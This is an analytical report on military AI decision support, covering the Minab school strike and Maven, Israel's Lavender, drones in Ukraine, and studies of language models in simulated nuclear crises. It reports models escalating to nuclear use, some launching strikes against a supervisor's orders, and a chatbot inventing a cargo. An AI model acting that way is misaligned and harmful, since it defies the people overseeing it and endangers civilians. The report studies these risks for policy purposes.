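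The Pentagon has not published its own findings. Democratic senators demanded them in July, the same month CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had yet to release them. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul.

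Satellite images, maps and lists of victims show where the school was, what it looked like and who died there. Almost all the information about why American staff selected it comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### Seven chances to stop the error

Bloomberg published the fullest account in September, based on information from officials involved in the Pentagon's review. Torpey (2026) summarises it for the technology site Gizmodo in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. Bloomberg's account and other reports indicate that seven barriers failed, were missing or may have been skipped. Barriers that act before Maven produces a recommendation are prevention, and those that act afterwards are containment.

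| Barrier | Type | What went wrong | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target database | Prevention | It still listed the building as military | Unnamed officials, though satellite images confirm that the building had changed |
| Analyst's note from 2019 | Prevention | It stayed in a tool with no link to the database | Unnamed officials |
| Satellite imagery | Prevention | It was about seven years old | Press reports |
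| Target vetting | Prevention | Unclear whether anyone did it | No public information |
| Civilian-harm staff | Both | The teams had shrunk, and none of them reviewed the site before launch | A named former official on some of the cuts, unnamed officials on the rest |
| Final review of targets | Containment | The pace left little time for it | The pace is public, but its effect rests on unnamed officials |
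| Warning about stale data | Containment | Some staff expected one from Maven, and none came | Unnamed officials |

The database had been wrong for about nine years. Commercial satellite images suggest that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps. The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation.

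One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that had no connection to MIDB. The note never reached the people who planned the strike. Accounts differ on what the analyst wrote. The Decoder and Torpey describe remarks about changes at the site, whereas an official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. A note identifying a school should have disqualified the target immediately, while a note about changes would only have prompted someone to look again.

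Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the database. This looks like a common-cause failure, since any review that started from the database would have repeated its mistake. Another such review would have added very little, but a link between the two systems might have been enough to expose the mistake.

Old imagery is a weaker explanation than it seems. If the pictures were seven years old, they dated from about 2019, after the walls went up and after the image with the playground markings, so they should have shown a school unless they were much less detailed than the commercial ones. Newer pictures might not have helped unless a person or program checked them for signs of civilian use. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that reviewers who noticed an anomaly would normally have asked for software to compare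 images and look for changes. That check would not catch an error nobody suspected, and it is unclear whether anyone requested it in this case.

American doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. US Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but nobody has said publicly whether it used this step. If it skipped vetting, an obvious remedy is to make the step compulsory. The problem is worse if staff vetted the target and still missed a school that anyone could find on Google Maps.

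### Fewer people to look for civilians

Staff who specialise in preventing civilian harm keep the no-strike list up to date, which helps prevent bad recommendations from Maven, and can review the targets it proposes, which helps contain them. According to Bloomberg's sources, the number of these staff across the Defense Department had fallen by roughly 90 per cent in recent years, to fewer than 20. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one.

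Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the centre's work on updating no-strike lists stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff. By Bryant's account, the list was already out of date before the cuts, and people at the Pentagon knew this while he worked there.

Suppose that checking one planned target for civilians takes half an hour. Ten people working eight-hour days could check 1,000 targets in just over six days, while one person would need more than twelve working weeks. The real list was probably longer, and a larger team would have repeated MIDB's error if it had consulted nothing else. But searching for the site's name or looking at a public map would have given the team independent evidence.

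The calculation also affects how far the pace of the strikes can explain the failure. Bloomberg's sources said, plausibly, that striking more than 1,000 targets in a day left less time for extra confirmations. But the base at Minab was a fixed site that had probably been on American lists for years, so staff could have checked it before the war, when they had more time. Even in a rapid opening attack, staff need to make rapid checks only on targets that appear or move at the last moment.

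The last barrier in the table did not exist. Some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, and Bloomberg's sources could not explain why they expected this. A data-age check would have been useful, as in the earlier depot example. Wrongly believing that the software has such a check may be worse than knowing it doesn't, because a reviewer who thinks the software has checked the dates has less reason to check them.

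### People or software?

In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. They thought AI was unlikely to have made this error, since it can take in far more information and a simple internet search would have found the school. The same month, Baker complained that Congress and the press were asking whether Anthropic's Claude had picked the school, when the targeting ran on Maven. Claude was, however, built into Maven, where it summarised documents.

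By September, Bloomberg's sources were calling overreliance on Maven one of three main failures, alongside bad intelligence and old imagery. Staff had entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidate targets, and the software had recommended striking it on the first day.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. According to the March reports, the error started when people entered the wrong information and failed to correct it. The September report helps explain why nobody caught it, since others seem to have relied on the software for a check it did not do. Albergotti's own article quotes Jack Shanahan, the first head of Project Maven, warning that people might rely too much on machine output and cut short their own review. If Bloomberg's sources are right, "humans, not AI" is therefore too simple an explanation. By the definition used here, the recommendation was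 a failure of the decision-support system even if the code worked as intended.

The September account deserves more weight, since its sources took part in the review and had six more months of evidence. It still calls for some caution, because officials may prefer to blame a supplier's product and people close to Palantir may prefer to blame the data. Torpey notes that several former senior officers now work for the company.

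Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. This may well be correct under the contracts, but it does not help a commander much, because a warning about deficient data may never be built if neither party has to provide it.

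After the strike, Palantir added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. These features have already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. By November the company was emphasising civilian protection more generally, and TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) connects this emphasis with the challenge the company faces in a divided Washington.

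The new features are containment, because they check for errors in targets that the system has already accepted. They could also support prevention if staff correct the database whenever a flag turns out to be right. The change suggests that a useful check was technically possible, but it doesn't prove that Palantir was at fault in February. How useful the check is depends on the share of bad targets it catches and the share of good ones it flags, neither of which has been published. If it flagged 10 per cent of 1,000 targets and each flag took half an hour to resolve, the staff would need 50 hours, which is manageable in the week before a war but difficult on its first day.

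The school's location would also have been a problem for automated rules. A rule that blocked every strike within 200 metres of a school might have put much of the neighbouring base off limits. A better rule might require a person to review such a site using current images and a map of each building.

### Lavender in Gaza

At Minab, the software recommended a building that people had already listed, whereas Israel's Lavender system reportedly chose individuals to target. In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender anonymously to +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news outlet, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. They said it scored residents of Gaza on how closely they resembled known members of armed groups, and at one point had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

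The officers said staff had checked a random sample of several hundred people and found that Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The army then allowed its officers to adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, and would take 9,250 hours at 15 minutes each. The short check could catch a woman on the list, because the fighters were supposed to be men. It could not catch a man who shared a militant's name or had inherited his telephone, both of which the officers mentioned. If most of the wrong names belonged to men, the review would have left the error rate close to 10 per cent.

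The 10 per cent figure is uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone would give a range of roughly 7 to 14 per cent. The figure also depends on who counts as a militant. One source said a broader definition had brought in police officers and civil defence workers. An error rate of 10 per cent would mean that 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were wrongly marked, but this is not a count of wrongful deaths, since Israel did not attack everyone on it.

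The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. A database that ranks people could fit both accounts, so part of the dispute may be about words. But a 20-second check and an independent examination can't both have been normal practice. Records of how long analysts spent on each target and how many targets they rejected would settle the matter, but Israel has not released any.

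### A person's decision in Ukraine

With many Ukrainian attack drones, an operator chooses the target on live video, and software then steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the radio link. Steering is not decision support, but these drones are relevant because developers who could automate more have generally left the decision to strike to a person.

Their usual reasons are both practical and legal. Both armies use Soviet-designed vehicles and sometimes similar clothing, so a model that recognises a tank or a soldier may fail to identify which side it belongs to. A soldier may also be trying to surrender. If the drone kills the wrong person, somebody has to be held responsible. After the Minab strike, a Ukrainian drone developer said it had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s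 AI targeting push*).

The Ukrainian drone operator has some of what a working override needs. The operator sees video that is a second or two old, considers one target at a time, and can hold off if something looks wrong. The reviewers of the Minab site had an old record and a list of many targets, so the Ukrainian arrangement is weak evidence that human approval works for long target lists. The operator also usually can't call the drone back once the link is lost, and jamming gives developers a strong incentive to let the software decide more.

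### The errors nobody has counted

The public evidence from these cases doesn't show how often people catch bad recommendations. Suppose the school was the only wrong target that American forces hit on the first day. Maven might have recommended only that one wrong target, in which case human review stopped none, or it might have recommended 20, of which staff rejected 19, or 95 per cent.

The published totals reveal little about how often the systems are wrong. The Decoder writes that Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and O'Connor writes that the allies struck more than 1,000. Nobody has published how many suggestions the staff rejected, or how many of the places they hit were empty or misidentified. Averted errors occasionally become public, but these reports don't establish how many errors are averted. Torpey, for example, mentions a special operations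 analyst whose chatbot invented a cargo of nuclear weapon components on a Chinese-flagged ship, which American forces then nearly boarded.

There is also no comparison with an unaided staff working at the same speed. People make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after target databases had kept its old address. Maven did not create the error at Minab either. A slower campaign with the same database might also have hit the school, or it might have left time for someone to check a map.

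Albergotti argues that AI may make war safer for civilians overall, and compares it with self-driving cars, which have horrific accidents but fewer fatal ones than human drivers. The argument has some force, because software can compare every site on a list with current images and public maps before each strike, which no staff has time to do. That would probably have saved the children at Minab. But the comparison with cars is hard to support, because a car company can measure its crashes per mile against the figure for human drivers, whereas no armed force has published its rate of wrong strikes, with or without AI.

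*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation with Airwars, finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. It describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that, according to the survivor, killed two farm labourers and maimed a third. The American military rejected this account. If it is right, the software correctly found a vehicle and people wrongly took it for a threat, much as in the depot example. A rise in deaths would not by itself prove that Maven caused them, because the intensity of the fighting also changes from year to year.

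Even if AI lowers the share of strikes that go wrong, it may raise the number of wrong strikes. A staff that strikes 300 targets a day without AI and gets 2 per cent wrong hits 6 wrong targets, while a staff that strikes 1,000 with AI and gets 1 per cent wrong hits 10. Whether the second staff does more harm over a whole war depends on whether the extra strikes shorten the war. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. By July, the head of Central Command had reportedly said that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in November.

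Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, takes a position between these two. In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies current practice can make the same errors faster. He also thinks tools could help prevent harm, but says militaries rarely ask suppliers for such features and so don't get them. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody assesses the results after a strike. Without this assessment, an armed force can't tell whether Palantir's new checks, or any other change, have made its targeting better or worse.

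## Which decisions should AI be kept out of?

If an armed force can neither make a failure rare enough nor contain it, it can choose not to use the software for that type of decision. This sets the number of AI-assisted decisions in the expected-harm formula to zero, but people still have to make the decisions, and their errors can also cause harm.

Three questions help identify decisions that AI should be kept out of: can the harm from wrong advice be reversed, is there time to check the advice before acting, and can staff verify it against independent evidence or a record of similar cases? There should be a strong presumption against using AI when the harm would be irreversible and staff lack either the time or the means to verify the advice. A lack of time or means matters less when the harm is reversible.

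| Decision | Reversible? | Time to check? | Verifiable? | Reasonable role for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a drone for another look | Yes | Yes | Yes | Act alone |
| Striking the depot | No | Usually | Yes, by asking the liaison officer | Recommend, subject to an independent check |
| Firing at an incoming missile | No | Seconds | Largely, by testing in advance | Recommend, within strict limits |
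| Judging whether an enemy means to attack | Not once forces move | Sometimes | Rarely | Supply facts only |
| Using nuclear weapons | No | Perhaps minutes | Not fully | None |

Missile defence is a hard case. The crew has too little time to check the software's output, which is a reason to keep AI out, but without software they may die because nobody can calculate an interception by hand. Engineers can at least run the software on thousands of recorded radar tracks and count its mistakes, which they cannot do with software that judges an enemy's intentions.

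AI advice is hardest to check when it concerns whether to go to war. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) compares such advice with military codes. The failure of a code eventually becomes apparent, as when American codebreakers read the travel plans of the Japanese admiral Yamamoto in 1943 and shot down his aircraft. But if a government launches a pre-emptive strike because software misread troop movements, nobody can find out what the other side would have done. These decisions also usually involve a new enemy, so there are few similar cases to learn from.

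Preparation can change which decisions AI should be kept out of. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law describes a hypothetical case in which software warns that Russian tanks are crossing the Suwalki Gap, the land link between Poland and Lithuania, and proposes responses. With minutes to act and no practical way to verify the warning, commanders might rely on it entirely. A separate line to another sensor, like the one that exposed NORAD's false alarm in 1979, would let them check it.

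### When the adversary reacts

The 2023 CSET brief by Hoffman and Kim describes three ways AI failures could escalate a crisis, illustrated with invented scenarios.

Accidental escalation starts when an offensive operation that uses AI, or interferes with an adversary's AI, has effects that nobody planned. Suppose the corps's cyber unit feeds false data to the enemy's vehicle-recognition software. The enemy's air defences share that software and begin to report bombers that aren't there, so the enemy launches fighters and disperses its missiles. The corps can end its operation within a minute, but it cannot recall the enemy's fighters. To explain the mistake, it would have to admit the attack, and the enemy would have little reason to believe the rest of the explanation.

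Inadvertent escalation starts with bad information from a system that is insecure, poorly trained or applied to the wrong problem. Suppose software mistakes a neighbour's exercise for preparations to invade, and a general sends two brigades to the border as a precaution. The neighbour responds by calling up its reserves. An analyst who later checks the original warning is likely to confirm it, because the neighbour now has real reserves at the border, even though it called them up only in response to the brigades.

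Discovering that an intruder has compromised an AI system can lead a country to escalate deliberately. Suppose engineers find an intruder in the AI software that protects a country's missile submarines. They should isolate the system, and doing so stops the intruder, but it also leaves the country's leaders unsure whether the submarines would survive an attack. If the leaders think war is close, that uncertainty adds to the pressure on them, and they may decide to strike first.

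Hoffman and Kim advise armed forces to give AI narrow questions, leave interpreting an adversary's intent to people, and consider ruling out AI in some areas. They also want the United States to commit to restraint in attacking other countries' AI systems where the risk of escalation is significant.

Under this advice, the corps could ask its software how many launchers had left their garrison, and an officer would judge why they had left. This division is hard to maintain, because if the software chooses which 10 of 500 reports the officer reads, it has already influenced the officer's judgement. Kenneth Payne of King's College London told Axios that models are already "advising and shaping the discussion of human strategists" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

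### Language models in simulated crises

To test how language models handle such judgements, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, had five models play the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and some used nuclear weapons in rare cases. The full paper, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), describes this as an illustrative proof of concept. Two other 2024 studies found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts and that the models' advice changed when researchers reworded or repeated the question.

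*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes tests of 12 newer models by Xu and colleagues in 2025. In those tests, some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not remove the danger.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the most detailed simulation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, each model assessed the crisis, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities.

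At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets, in 95 per cent of the games. The only exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. Escalation reached threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent of games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

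Twelve games had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It lost every open-ended game against the other models but won 75 per cent of those with a deadline. In one game, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose multiple nuclear strikes on the last turn. Claude's escalation was similarly high with and without a deadline, so the effect of deadlines varies by model. A staff that tests a model only in exercises without time pressure could be unprepared for how it behaves in a crisis.

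However, Payne's game rewarded escalation. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. A threat against cities took full effect only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario with a deadline, the models were told that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios, and that 21 games are too few for robust statistics.

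He also added random accidents that made some actions more extreme than the ones the model chose. These accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, questions the design of the accident rule.

### Nuclear threats and unstable answers

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a much larger set of shorter tests in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country each model advised, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. Threats to use them were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

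Part of the gap between 2 and 95 per cent arises because the first figure is a share of choices and the second is a share of games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or 31 choices per game. If each choice independently had a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one. Differences in scoring, scenarios and models may account for the rest.

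For a military staff, inconsistent answers may matter more than the averages. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent of the questions, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff could ask each question several times and distrust any advice that changed, but consistent advice is not necessarily safe. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

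The language a model reasons in can also affect its decisions. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single move in a board game where a nuclear strike guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. Touchent used a game because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When Touchent told it to do all its reasoning in English, the rate rose from 40 to 93 per cent. Five of the models launched in most runs whatever the language.

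### Do the games predict real advice?

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both work on wargames, object that games between language models provide data about language models, while wargames exist to study human judgement. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) suggests that models escalate because of the text they were trained on. Writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. If this explanation is right, the games may not predict human crises, but the same bias could affect a model's advice to a real staff.

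Prompts can also reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues with one small model. Prompting the model to consider de-escalation before acting lowered the average escalation score by 57 per cent, and reducing the randomness of its output lowered the score by up to 48 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

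Their result is useful but inconclusive. They did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their goals, and a model that always recommends restraint would give bad advice during a real attack. If fewer than 50 extra words can halve escalation, other short additions might increase it.

Real staff also ask open questions and supply their own documents. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the listed options in a sample of crisis questions, the models did so in 19 per cent of answers. The games are therefore poor evidence of how often a model would advise a general to escalate. They are better evidence that the advice can change with the wording, the language or a deadline, and staff have no correct answer to check it against. These are good reasons to keep such models from recommending how far to escalate, even if they recommend escalation no more often than people do.

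### Promises about nuclear weapons

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said this in some form.

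The promise is narrow. A president who ordered a launch because software reported incoming missiles would have kept it, even though the software largely determined the decision. The promise is also hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under an earlier treaty could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by measuring neutrons, and point out that nobody has a comparable test for AI. They also note that the United States plans to connect nuclear command and control to its planned joint command network, which relies on AI to interpret incoming information.

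Traditional arms control has weakened. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements covering AI and nuclear weapons together may still have better prospects than agreements on either subject alone.

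In September 2026, members of a US-China expert dialogue that helps inform official discussions urged both governments to go further. They warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). The proposals include a red line around nuclear systems, human control over major cyberattacks and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI (The Jerusalem Post, *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*). A hotline would help most with accidental escalation, because the corps in the first scenario could use it to explain quickly what had happened, although the enemy might still not believe it.

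### The risk of refusing a good warning

People misjudge intent even without AI, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that psychology and organisational behaviour will do more than the technology itself to shape how people use AI and how it affects nuclear risk. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* says that most research on AI and future war focuses more on risks and ethics than on the bargaining advantages AI might bring.

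A warning aid can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose a country faces one real attack in 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years. The aid raises its staff's chance of spotting the preparations in time from 70 to 90 per cent, but it also gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of quiet weeks, or about ten times in all. On average, the country gets one extra timely warning for every 50 false alarms.

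Suppose an AI warning aid produces 50 false alarms for each extra correct warning. The false alarms are well worth accepting if each one only sends a satellite to take another picture. But if each one puts the country's forces on alert, and one such alert in 50 starts a war, the aid will cause as many wars as it gives extra warnings. The country could therefore use the aid to decide where to look, but require evidence from another source before any forces move.

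A complete ban may also be hard to enforce. Elbaum and Panter think that national-security agencies will inevitably adopt language models because demand is high. If officers use the models despite a ban, they will be relying on untested tools, and nobody will know which parts of a briefing AI wrote. An armed force could instead allow AI summaries, label them clearly, and have a separate group of analysts judge the enemy's intent from the original reports before seeing the summaries. Those analysts would need time to read the reports, so this suits a crisis that develops over days better than a missile warning.

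## How do armed forces strike the balance today?

Armed forces mostly balance prevention and containment through general safety rules, many of which are older than the AI they now govern. American programme managers use the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), a standard with a scope ranging from explosives to software.

The manager rates each hazard on two scales. Severity runs from negligible to catastrophic, and anything that could kill a person is catastrophic. Probability runs from frequent to improbable, with a separate level for hazards that designers have eliminated. A matrix converts each pair of ratings into a risk level of high, serious, medium or low.

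In the worked example, 4 wrong nominations a week get past both of the corps's checks. Some would send rockets into an empty field, but others would kill people, and the matrix counts a weekly error as frequent, so the risk is high. If the corps buys both the better software and the better training, 1 error a week still gets through, and the risk is still high. The rating for a deadly hazard stays high until the hazard becomes "remote", meaning unlikely to happen in the life of any one system. Using a smaller bomb doesn't lower the rating either, because the matrix classes one death as catastrophic, the same as fifty. The matrix shows that the corps has a serious problem, but it is little use for choosing between two partial remedies.

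The original standard was also a poor fit for this kind of error because it mainly covered accidents to a force's own people and property. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes a modest change made in September 2023, which defined civilian harm and added it to the examples of requirements that a programme should identify. The Pentagon's civilian-harm plan had called for features such as the ability to abort a weapon after launch or adjust its explosive power, both forms of containment.

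### Human review comes last

The standard lists the ways to reduce a risk in order of decreasing effectiveness.

| Order | Measure | In the corps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose a design without the hazard | The software finds vehicles but never nominates buildings |
| 2 | Alter the design to make accidents rarer or less severe | The software needs two unrelated sources before it nominates a building |
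| 3 | Add engineered features | A simple program blocks nominations near sites on the no-strike list |
| 4 | Add warnings | The screen shows "no-strike list out of date" |
| 5 | Use signs, procedures and training | The analyst, legal adviser and commander review each nomination |

The list ranks measures from best to worst by how well they work when people are tired, rushed or mistaken. Prevention does not always rank above containment. The blocking program in the third row is a containment measure, but it ranks above training clerks to keep the database current, which is prevention.

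Human review is in the bottom row, and the standard advises against relying on that row alone when a hazard could kill. The advice is a "should", so a manager can ignore it. Policy on military AI, by contrast, tends to emphasise human review, and its most familiar promise is that a person will exercise judgement before anyone uses force.

Human reviewers are still worth keeping after the engineered features are added, because a court can hold them responsible and they may save a clinic that is missing from the no-strike list. But their value doesn't justify leaving those features out, as the corps did when it let its software read a two-week-old list without a warning.

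### Credit for independent checks

The department does not use its probability scale for software. The standard states that the chance of a software failure is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on past data. This is sensible for a one-off program that controls a missile, but too pessimistic for an image classifier. Testers can estimate how often a classifier fails by running it on 3,000 new cases, provided those cases resemble the ones it will process in use.

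The standard instead asks how much control the software has, using five categories:

- **Autonomous** software controls hazardous equipment and nobody can step in.
- **Semi-autonomous** software leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to step in, or displays information on which an operator must act at once.
- **Redundant fault tolerant** software needs someone to complete its commands, or informs critical decisions, and has several independent safeguards behind it.
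- **Influential** software informs decisions about lesser hazards.
- **No safety impact** covers the rest.

The software's category determines how much work engineers must do before fielding it. Where a failure could kill, autonomous and semi-autonomous software both need analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing. Redundant software does not need the code analysis, and influential software needs neither the code analysis nor the design analysis.

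The corps's system probably belongs in the semi-autonomous category, though it fits none of the categories neatly. It is not "influential", because that category is reserved for information that could not lead to death or severe injury, although a supplier has an obvious reason to use the label for software that only informs people. The redundant category requires independent safeguards, and at the depot everyone consulted the same record. Still, "redundant" is easier to defend than "influential", since an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all serve as safeguards.

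In effect, a programme that can show good containment is allowed to do less prevention. Under Ehrlich and Becker's model of self-protection and self-insurance, this would be justified as long as the containment is real. If the programme counts three people reading the same database as three safeguards, it has reduced its testing without gaining any containment in return.

The standard governs how officials make decisions but does not prevent them from making bad ones. It does not forbid a manager to skip the analysis, but the manager must record the resulting risk as high and then either pay for the work or ask a senior official to accept the risk, with the agreement of a representative of the users. The standard applies to a supplier only if the contract calls for it.

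Engineers have known for some time that MIL-STD-882E needs revising for AI. In a 2023 talk, Green pointed out that it contained no guidance on machine learning. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in a work also titled *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that the Air Force would prepare a new edition, 882F, in stages if senior officials agreed. That edition does not seem to have appeared. A catalogue lists the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) as current, and the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a local safety instruction dated 1 May, still refers to 882E.

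### The directive on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 aims both to prevent failures and to contain them. FAS's *weapons autonomy* quotes the 2012 edition, whose guidelines were meant "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The 2023 edition, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, keeps both aims. It calls for realistic testing to prevent failures, including tests against an enemy who adapts, and limits the consequences by saying that a weapon must stop or request operator input if it can't complete an attack as its commander intended.

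Critics say the directive leaves out decision-support systems, and they are largely right. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The corps's software falls outside this definition because a person approves the targets it selects before artillery engages them. The directive's category of semi-autonomous weapons includes functions such as cueing targets to an operator, so it may well cover software built into a particular launcher. A platform like Maven, which gathers data for many units and weapons, is much harder to fit into that category. An engineer could therefore face a stricter review for a drone that picks out one tank than for software that ranks 1,000 buildings.

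Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a draft subcommittee text from May 2026, would close the gap by requiring the Pentagon to extend its policy to AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about using force. The new policy would cover testing, human involvement, records for auditors and rapid retesting after changes. It is hard to decide which tools the policy should cover, because even a weather forecast can materially influence a decision to bomb. If every forecasting tool needed a weapon-style review, officials would soon look for exemptions.

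The presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by early September, and annual reviews after that. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) suggests that the update may relax the requirements for non-lethal or lower-risk uses while keeping a human in the loop for lethal systems. A tool that only advises could belong to either category. The memorandum also called for standard testing methods for high-security AI systems within 120 days, and it dropped much of the layered review that the Biden administration had required before systems were fielded.

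### Britain, NATO and the new American law

Britain avoids the gap with a directive on AI rather than on weapons. Part 1 of JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, sets requirements for dependable AI across the ministry, so it covers a target-ranking tool whether or not anybody calls the tool a weapon. It puts into practice the ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. One principle requires systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure, which is mostly prevention. Another requires clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life, which is mostly containment. Ministry staff have to follow the directive, and contracts can extend its requirements to suppliers, but it is policy, so ministers can change it without asking Parliament.

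NATO's six principles of responsible use, agreed in 2021, include two that closely match the Pentagon's "reliable" and "governable". They are political commitments, so an ally that fielded an untested targeting tool would probably face little more than embarrassment in front of other members.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the American defence act, imposes the strongest obligation. It requires the Pentagon to build a standard framework for assessing AI models and then assess every major AI system against it. The framework must include performance standards, documentation, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles.

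Nearly all of the listed contents concern prevention. They include no fallback for a system that fails, no measure of what share of errors its reviewers catch, and no test of whether its checks rely on the same database. Officials may add such things, because the list allows whatever else the team considers appropriate. Security rules may also bring some isolation, as might the separate AI cybersecurity policy that the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires.

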